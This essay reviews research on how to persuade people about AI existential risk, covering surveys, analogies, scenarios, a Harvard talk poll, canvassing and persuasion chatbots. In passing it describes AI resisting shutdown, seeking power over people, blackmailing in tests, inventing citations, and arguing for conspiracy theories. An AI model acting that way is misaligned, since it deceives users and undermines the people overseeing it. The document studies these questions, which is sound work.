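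These clusters are tendencies, and they overlap. 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. The clusters are still useful for choosing an argument. The 37% who expected AI systems to remain tools without goals reject a premise of the argument about goal-directed systems, so a more vivid account of what a hostile system might do is unlikely to persuade them. The gradual argument doesn't require that premise.

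Field also randomly assigned the experts one of four texts to read between two sets of ratings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk

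Readers rated Russell's excerpt most favourably. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *WIRED* article produced similar responses. Field interprets this as a sign that the two worldviews resist change. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Even if each person's earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.8, the study could reliably detect only a difference between two texts of at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. It could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for one text.

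Field suggests that experts may be sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts who knew the concept, 15% thought that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern could cause the familiarity. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate the risks was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

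Much longer exposure didn't produce agreement either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. Ignorance of the arguments can hardly explain that result, so it is better evidence than Field's that people with settled views are hard to persuade. It may not apply to members of the public who have barely considered the question.

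Research on what experts disagree about could help researchers choose which arguments to test. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers it close to certain, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

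To persuade someone like LeCun, an advocate should therefore explain why a failure might be impossible to reverse, not why extinction would be bad. But Koçak and colleagues found that, across all the topics they studied, speakers on the podcast left about a third of their causal claims unstated. The four-sentence pitch has the same fault, since it leaves out why a machine would try to take control.

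## Analogies, scenarios and human-like language

Campaigners often use comparisons and stories to explain what the short versions leave out, such as why a machine would seek power or how it could get it. A comparison can make a premise quick to grasp, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. *Against most AI risk analogies*, a 2024 essay by Matthew Barnett, argues that people constantly mistake comparisons for arguments, and that speakers choose them for the image they evoke. Cotra, for instance, once repeated a comparison between developing AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a careful upbringing doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI will be more like the chimpanzee or the dog.

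Barnett would replace most analogies with detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. One commenter replied that Barnett's own forecast, in which people shape helpful AI systems that fit into society, also relies on informal comparison, but less openly. The commenter has a point, because nobody can study systems that don't exist yet. An analogy can still be useful if the speaker knows which premise it supports and the comparison holds for that premise.

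### Five comparisons and the premises they support

Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. This illustrates part of premise 4, that AI systems will seek power over people, with a system that has no hatred or desire to rule. But the story assumes the system has a terrible goal, so it can't support premise 3, that developers will fail to find or fix such goals. Many listeners will think of a remedy, such as asking for only a thousand paperclips. A modern language model would also probably understand what its user meant, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad tried Russell's cancer example.

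Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends on what humans do. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, a version of the second species argument in the AI Impacts survey. It supports premise 5, that AI systems will succeed in taking power, by showing that greater intelligence can bring control over a stronger species. But people design AI systems, train them, test them before use and supply their electricity, while gorillas had no such influence over humans. The comparison also treats AI as a species with interests of its own, which is roughly what premises 2 to 4 are supposed to establish.

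It can even weaken the case for worrying. A reader of Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* argued that mice and frogs in a sense created humans, that machines will succeed humans in the same way, and that nobody should be sad about it. The reader accepted premise 5 but rejected premise 9, that losing control without choosing to would be a catastrophe.

Someone who plays chess against a world champion can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. This analogy is a good answer to people who won't believe in an AI takeover until they hear exactly how it would happen. But chess players start with equal forces. The best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only its king and pawns, and in a conflict with AI, humans would begin with the armies, factories and power stations. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the critic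 Clara Collier argues that no particular level of intelligence is enough for world domination, because the outcome also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. The analogy also assumes that the two sides are opponents, so it can't explain why AI would oppose people.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to support premise 3. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception and love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. By analogy, a system that developers train to be helpful may end up wanting something quite different. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, disagree in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They object that evolution could change only genomes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more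 like an upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

The researcher Quintin Pope adds that evolution couldn't discourage people from wanting ice cream because there was none when human tastes evolved, according to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Developers, unlike evolution, can penalise behaviour they don't want. These objections make evolution a poor guide to how often training will go wrong, but they don't remove the problem. Developers can penalise only what a system does during training, and a much more powerful system would have options that were absent during training, much as modern humans have ice cream and their ancestors didn't.

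*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a closer comparison for gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Breeders, like developers, look at what they have produced and choose what to keep. Selective breeding produced the golden retriever, but it also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because the breathing problems came with the face that breeders wanted.

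Comparisons with nuclear weapons are usually meant to show why rival countries might agree to limits on AI. Hinton, quoted in *Against most AI risk analogies*, said that everyone loses in a nuclear war and that the same is true if AI takes over. The comparison doesn't support any claim about what AI systems would do, because a warhead has no goals. Listeners may also conclude that whoever owns the most powerful AI will be safest, so their own country should build it first. Carlsmith prefers to compare AI to an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain once it gets out.

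### Whether to embrace the Terminator

In the *Terminator* films, a military AI system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, although most of the action concerns androids. People who explain AI risk have often rejected comparisons with the films. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that such films had damaged work on AI risk by making people think of robots with a deep loathing for humanity. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

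skluug, a pseudonymous forum writer who responded to Piper, points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the second film, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to pull the plug, so it fights back. This is the coffee robot's reason for disabling its off switch, and the film therefore illustrates premise 4 better than most of the short versions do. skluug also thinks that denying the likeness is dishonest and bad strategy. If a speaker says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something.

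The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, agrees, provided that the speaker makes clear that the worry is Skynet and not the androids. He also likes how the Terminator films treat politics. The heroes try to prevent the catastrophe by destroying one company's research, but the third film shows that they only delayed it. Yglesias thinks the same would happen in reality because of competition between rival militaries. *KISS AI Safety* also supports the comparison but suggests correcting details such as the robot skeletons, since a real AI system would probably use a virus.

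The Terminator analogy still fails in important ways. Humans and machines in the films fight a fairly even war, which skluug admits is unrealistic if the machines are superintelligent. Skynet also turns on people suddenly, so the films don't help explain gradual disempowerment. Someone who expects a war may not recognise a slow loss of influence as the same kind of danger. Viewers may also remember Arnold Schwarzenegger much better than Skynet's motives.

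Neither side has tested its advice, and the right answer probably depends on the audience. Engineers and officials may stop listening at the mention of a killer robot, while someone who has never thought about the subject may find the film a helpful starting point. A sensible compromise would be to mention the film only if a listener brings it up, and then to accept the part about the off switch and correct the rest.

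### A story with dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail how a fictional American company might use its AI systems to speed up its own research while racing against a Chinese rival. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

A scenario can explain things that a single comparison can't, such as how competition could lead people to ignore warning signs. In her comment, Collier praised the scenario for having humanity fail for plausible human reasons rather than because success was impossible. This lets readers ask what people should have done differently.

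*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the main disagreement over such scenarios. Supporters argue that the detail forces critics to identify which step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a scenario can be implausible even if each step is plausible. This is often called the conjunction problem, and it arises because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for Carlsmith's premises.

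Adding an event to a story can make it feel more likely, although the longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though their scenario included the first group's event.

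Readers who find *AI 2027* convincing should be careful not to confuse vividness with probability. But the low probability of one scenario is little evidence about the overall risk. People have reason to lock their doors even though a burglar probably won't come through the kitchen window at three o'clock next Tuesday morning.

Optimism can also depend on many things going right. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin.

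*AI 2027* has since moved its median forecasts later, towards 2030. Events could still follow the scenario's course a few years late, but many readers will treat a year in the title as the prediction. The advantage of dates is that they let people check whether events are following the story, and critics of Yudkowsky and Soares complain that their book offers no such test.

### A book of parables

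Barnett and colleagues observe that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with an allegory or is a story. The chapter on why AI systems would have bad goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company called Galvanic and its AI, Mink. One of the book's three parts is entirely about the rise of a fictional AI called Sable. A parable lets readers follow the reasoning without knowing anything about neural networks. But Mink's story is invented, so it can illustrate the book's prediction but isn't evidence for it.

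Barnett and colleagues say that the chapter cites almost no research on real AI systems. The book's online appendix does list six kinds of evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this behaviour is just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that it is rare and distinctly human. They are probably right that "alien" is the wrong word, but humans have often taken power from other humans, and a more capable system with similar drives might do the same.

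Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour by current models as only weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, so the friendliness is weak evidence of what they would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Although they criticise argument by analogy, they use one here, and it is flawed because nobody repeatedly trained the co-worker to look generous.

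The book claims that humanity will get only one try at making superintelligence safe, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Collier argues that this makes sense only if AI improves very suddenly, since slower progress would give people time to learn from systems that were dangerous but not yet unbeatable. Yet the book discusses sudden progress in only two sentences of its introduction and never defends the assumption. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on sudden progress, but Collier wasn't persuaded.

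The book's appendix also answers the objection that AI might improve slowly. If people tried to enslave dragons, it wouldn't matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would roast people anyway. The analogy assumes that people couldn't learn from young dragons how to make adult ones safe, which is the point in dispute. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and fixed problems. That is evidence that gradual improvement can work. But those models weren't powerful enough to stop OpenAI from correcting them, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about systems that would be.

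Reviewers disagreed about how much these weaknesses matter in a book for the general public. Lawfare's review praised the prose but called the thesis unproven, because the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it deeply flawed but worth heeding in many respects, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, another prominent blogger, both recommended it to general readers, though they were less certain than its authors.

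Part of the disagreement is about tone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander observes that moderates and MIRI each believe their own style is both more honest and better public relations. The book's early ratings were high, at 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, but people who buy and rate a book with this title are hardly typical. The closest thing to an audience test of the book's argument is a Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied.

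### Testing human-like wording

Many of these stories describe AI systems as wanting, deciding and lying, as people do. Even ordinary grammar can make AI sound human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT sound like an intentional speaker. Critics fear that such language exaggerates what AI can do and distorts public opinion.

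*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 Americans with no background in computer science about AI, before and after each read one of five randomly assigned packets of three articles. Four of the packets were neutral explanations, two about language models and two about the recommendation systems that companies such as Netflix use. Each pair had the same content, but one version used human-like language and the other avoided it. For instance, a statement that nobody fully understands language models used the phrase "think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

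The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, by between about 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, and were inconclusive on the other. For belief that people could lose control of AI, the combined evidence favoured no effect by about 7 to 1. For language models alone, the ratio was only 1.9 to 1, which is also inconclusive.

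These figures are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Hou and colleagues based them on expected effects of about an eighth of each scale, which is several times the typical effect of a political message. When they halved the expected size, the evidence against an effect on belief in loss of control became inconclusive for recommendation systems too. The packets were neutral, so the experiment didn't test whether describing AI as wanting to survive makes a warning more persuasive.

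Wording may have more effect on what kind of mind people think AI has, which Hou and colleagues didn't ask about. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports such an effect in its title. The two results are compatible, because someone could see a chatbot as more like a person without changing their opinion of safety testing.

The fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues call "Doomsday", covered the dangers of AI and was read by 97 people. It contained extracts from a CAIS paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail experiment. Afterwards, readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 36.87). The evidence on whether their belief in loss of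 control changed was inconclusive (Bayes factor of 0.68).

All three figures compare answers before and after reading, without a control group, but the readers of the neutral packets answered the same questions and can serve as one. Their view of AI's effect on society became about 0.1 points more positive on average, while the Doomsday group's became 0.4 points more negative, a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. The difference for safety testing was also about half a point. The Doomsday packet therefore probably changed these opinions, at least for a few minutes.

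The result for loss of control is harder to interpret because people answered different questions before and after. The first set included mild claims, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. The second included the much stronger claim that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The packet may therefore have made people more willing to believe in loss of control, an effect that the change in questions would have hidden. Hou and colleagues didn't test this difference between groups.

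People also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and an AI model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues claim strong evidence that the Doomsday packet increased such language, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. But in their appendix, they count anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, and in the paragraph after that claim, they call a slightly higher figure, 2.893, weak evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that frightening texts lead people to describe AI as more human.

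### The ideas that listeners already have

Changing a few verbs may have little effect partly because people already have firm ideas about AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for these ideas in about 370,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. They suggest that one of the most common is the science-fiction idea of AI as an advanced, human-like technology, which films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* have reinforced for decades. They doubt that anyone can stop people from seeing machines as human-like, and think it may be more realistic to steer people towards comparisons that match what AI can do.

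The interviewees disagreed over whether AI is a tool or something closer to a coworker. One called a chatbot an "early proto-entity", while another said "to me, it's still a tool". A researcher at a leading AI laboratory thought that even a superintelligent system might not be human-like, and described AI systems as a jumble of millions of personalities, probably without any overarching goal.

These ideas lead to different objections. Someone who sees AI as a tool will blame whoever gave the order, as one interviewee did. Like the experts in Field's survey who saw AI as a tool, they may also reject premise 2, that developers will build systems that plan towards goals. Someone who sees AI as a coworker may accept that premise but expect the system to be loyal, or to resent its treatment. One interviewee compared controlling advanced AI to slavery and predicted it would go as badly. A listener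 like this accepts the danger for a reason the technical argument doesn't use, and may stop worrying if told that AI has no feelings.

The interviewees all worked in AI, so their answers can't show how common each idea is among the public. But their range of views suggests that a campaigner shouldn't assume a general audience shares one picture of AI.

Listeners may also remember only part of a warning. Anthis and colleagues worry that a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" could be remembered as "superintelligence is coming", which might encourage investors to speed up development. Their main example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start the company.

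## What talks, articles and conversations change

Campaigners can say much more in an hour-long talk or a conversation than in a few paragraphs, and they can answer objections as people raise them. But most studies of how these formats change views on AI risk are small and lack control groups.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then led a discussion of about 35 minutes, in which he raised counterarguments gathered beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. Audience questions took up the last 13 minutes.

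Kestin and Soares ran the same anonymous poll before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both polls.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about one time in 8,500, so chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance.

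Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median can rise 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%.

People who knew little about the subject moved the most:

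| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one in four chance of both moving down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation for why no expert moved up is that they had already heard Soares's arguments.

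The pattern among the other groups is clearer. Different starting points don't explain it, because familiarity wasn't significantly related to people's first estimates. However, the poll asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might conclude that they had known little beforehand, and would also be more likely to have changed their estimate.

The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares consider this a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It may be, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the argument is sound.

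The audience was very unusual. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a mean answer of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard group already agreed with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. That left little room for agreement to rise. It ended at 96%, although strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. About half of the audience is also missing from the results. If the people who skipped the second poll were less impressed than the rest, the reported average change is too high.

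People answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". That assumption was the same both times, so it can't easily explain the rise. But it means 56.9% isn't the group's overall p(doom), because someone who expects governments to step in could give a high answer and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

Soares, a co-author of the study, was also the speaker, and Kestin was the moderator. This calls for more caution about their interpretation than about the numbers, since they report the raw counts and list most of these limitations themselves. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The 6-point rise is larger than typical demand effects online, but these effects may be stronger at a live talk. The event probably persuaded some newcomers, though the study can't show how much of their 12-point change was due to persuasion.

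### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of threats to humanity, ran an earlier test using real media coverage. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the study, which Alexia Georgiadis carried out in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific and divided them into ten surveys of 50. Each survey used either a video featuring Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie or Stephen Hawking, or one of seven newspaper and magazine articles.

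People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% after. They also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. On average, 40% of people met this test, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The list measures whether AI comes to mind, which it naturally would straight after a video about AI destroying humanity. A researcher from the Observatory later called these people "converted", which is too strong, because someone could add AI in third place and still think the danger is tiny.

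The scoring was also one-sided, as the reader Vasco Grilo pointed out. People whose estimates fell were counted as "no effect", the same as people who didn't change their minds. In the main AI Impacts round, the arguments raised 20% of estimates and lowered 15%. This scoring would count the 20% as successes and ignore the 15% who moved the other way. The average estimates avoid this problem because they include people whose estimates fell.

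Some items probably worked better than others. If all ten had been equally effective, each raising awareness in 40% of people, luck would typically produce a gap of about 21 points between the best and worst, but the actual gap was 38. Otto reports that videos did better than articles by 4.8 points on average, a statistically significant difference. But format wasn't the only difference between them. All three videos were in English, while three of the seven articles came from Dutch newspapers, and the items also differed in speaker, argument and length.

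The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the share of people who became more aware ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from *The Economist*. This time luck alone could explain most of the gap, since the highest and lowest of seven equally effective items would typically differ by about 19 points. The ranking also depended on the measure. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised people's estimates of the probability of extinction the most, by 11 points, while the Fox News video and the *Economist* item each raised them by about 8.

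These results are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they were shown anything, and in April 2023, 12.3% did. The Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". A message can only add AI to the list of someone who hasn't already named it, so the same video would probably score lower with an audience that had already heard the warning.

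### Why people overstate how much they have changed

The most impressive result in this field is still from Wilson's pilot study, in which 79 of 100 people said that a short text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Of those 79, 27 were slightly more concerned, 31 moderately and 21 much more, while two of the 100 were less concerned. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including answering the questions and, for most, entering payment details.

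Wilson asked, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI?" To answer accurately, people would have to remember how concerned they were three minutes earlier and compare that with how they felt now. Nobody had asked them earlier, so they had no previous answer to recall. It is easier to answer a slightly different question, such as whether they are concerned or whether the text was convincing. Someone whose concern was 7 out of 10 both before and after reading could therefore choose "much more concerned" in good faith because they agreed with the text.

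Asking readers for ratings before and after would have let the researcher calculate how much the ratings changed, though it wouldn't have removed demand effects. The 79% is best understood as evidence that most readers responded favourably to the texts.

### Doorsteps and political canvassing

Conversations can show which objections people have before a campaigner suggests any. In 2026, an independent researcher and two friends interviewed 101 people in and around New York about AI, all in person. They found about half by ringing doorbells and the rest in parks and on the street, and held around ten interviews in Spanish. Of the 96 people with an opinion on whether companies should develop superhuman AI, only two wanted it developed as fast as possible or under current rules.

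This survey measured existing views and did not test persuasion. Its method was also informal, because the researcher often let people answer in their own words and then offered the two or three closest options, which left room for judgement. People who open the door to a stranger with a survey may also differ from those who don't.

The comments are the most useful results. A couple of people feared for their own lives or their children's. Others refused to discuss superhuman AI because they considered it impossible, which amounts to rejecting premise 1. One person said that if God willed it, AI should have more control. Another thought the questions were pointless because someone would always build the technology, whatever the public wanted. A few people were worried about AI but opposed treaties and politicians who would limit it, because they didn't trust other countries or politicians.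 These last two objections concern the remedy, so more evidence about the danger wouldn't answer them.

Some people misheard a survey question that asked whether they would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported limits on developing more powerful AI. Several who hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they remembered "more powerful AI" and forgot "limits". The researcher eventually said the phrase twice. A campaigner who puts the important word early in a long sentence could easily have the same problem.

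Around the same time, a volunteer canvassing for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, made AI the main subject of conversation. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue attract so much interest. About 90% of voters stayed for the full conversation. Four to eight conversations an hour counted as persuasive, meaning that the voter took a leaflet or left contact details and seemed to the volunteer at least 15% more likely to support Bores. This measures support for a candidate and relies on the volunteer's own guess.

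The volunteer told voters that people could lose control of AI and that its developers don't know how it works. But other campaigners doubted that voters understood "losing control" as AI taking over. Ordinary people already have no control over how companies, employers and governments use AI, and the phrase describes that situation equally well. In one campaigner's experience, people mostly ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world like Skynet, but they take the question about jobs more seriously. A canvasser could check what voters have understood by asking them what losing control would look like.

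Wilson met two main objections in conversations with friends and family. One was that people have always feared new technology and the catastrophe never came. The other was that AI is just a machine without desires, so it has no reason to turn against anyone. Wilson found that a brief explanation of instrumental convergence often answered the second objection, although the text explaining it ranked last for concern in the pilot study. If that ranking wasn't due to chance, the explanation may work better as an answer to someone who has just asked why a machine would want anything.

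### Chatbots that argue the case

A chatbot can respond to each person's objections without a volunteer. Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) presents one that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone that existential risk is serious.) Samin had been talking to strangers, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, and listening for the piece of information each person was missing. The chatbot tries to do the same by asking for the user's age, profession and question or counterargument, then tailoring its reply to them.

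After a reply, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46, apparently out of 10. The scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion. One person gave a zero because they were already convinced, while some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, though Samin presumes that their minds hadn't changed either. Samin was most worried that people who leave a rating may differ from other users.

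Commenters on the forum LessWrong further criticized *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*. One suggested putting the Observatory's question on extinction to about 300 people before and after they used the chatbot, which would be a much better test, especially with a control group. Another told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and should stop. The chatbot kept replying that all six were loaded. This user already agreed that humanity should stop, so the chatbot was needlessly arguing for the claim that is hardest to defend.

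Inaccuracy was a more serious problem. A reader called titotal described the chatbot as a "lying propaganda bot" and posted a conversation in which every link it gave to support its claims was broken. It also attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a paper that contained neither.

Samin replied that the page warns users about invented links, that most conversations are about arguments and not surveys, and that the chatbot had said in the same conversation that surveys don't show most researchers expecting extinction. This is a fair defence against the charge of deliberate lying, but it does much less to reassure a newcomer, who can't tell which figures are real and may reasonably dismiss the whole argument after checking one. AISafety.info has a chatbot that draws on answers written by people and links to its sources. Samin considers it less able to handle unusual questions, but a campaigner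 who cares about being trusted has good reason to accept that limitation.

### Persuasive and inaccurate

Another reader asked Samin whether the same method could persuade people of something false, such as that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the method depends on being right, but kept the instructions private because others could adapt them to argue for anything.

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that accuracy is less of an advantage than Samin hoped. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots discuss a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants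 rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84), although far more of the claims made in favour were false. High user ratings are therefore not evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments made the chatbot much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. It then raised belief in them by only 4.6 points, but could still lower it by 11. Someone with a true message seems to lose little persuasive power by insisting on accuracy. This is less certain for AI risk, because fact-checkers can establish that a conspiracy theory is false but can't check whether AI will disempower humanity. The instruction should prevent made-up surveys, but it won't necessarily stop a chatbot from leaving out the best objections.

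The largest experiments on the subject found a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, and moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of methods, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

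The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and models that made many claims also made more mistakes. But accuracy and persuasiveness didn't always conflict. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without changing how persuasive it was. In practice, campaigners can give the chatbot facts that somebody has already checked.

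Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may also do little to weaken its effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and found that a chatbot was still effective when people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a different result for politics, where a general warning shown to some participants before they talked to a chatbot helped protect them from being persuaded. The difference may be due to the subject or the wording of the warning. Either way, a campaign that warns about AI deceiving people can hardly hide its own chatbot's purpose.

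### Dose, newcomers and lasting effects

None of these studies of AI risk randomly assigned people to a long or short version of the same message, so they don't establish whether longer exposure persuades more. In the Observatory's two rounds, longer articles tended to raise awareness more, and the tendency was weaker for videos. There were exceptions, such as a *Washington Post* article that did much worse than a *Salon* article of similar length. The longer items may also have been better.

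Comparing studies doesn't show a clear benefit from length either. Estimates rose by 6.8 points after a single article or video in the Observatory's first round and by 6.4 points after an hour at Harvard. The comparison is rough because the Harvard audience was already much more worried, and neither figure was measured against a control group.

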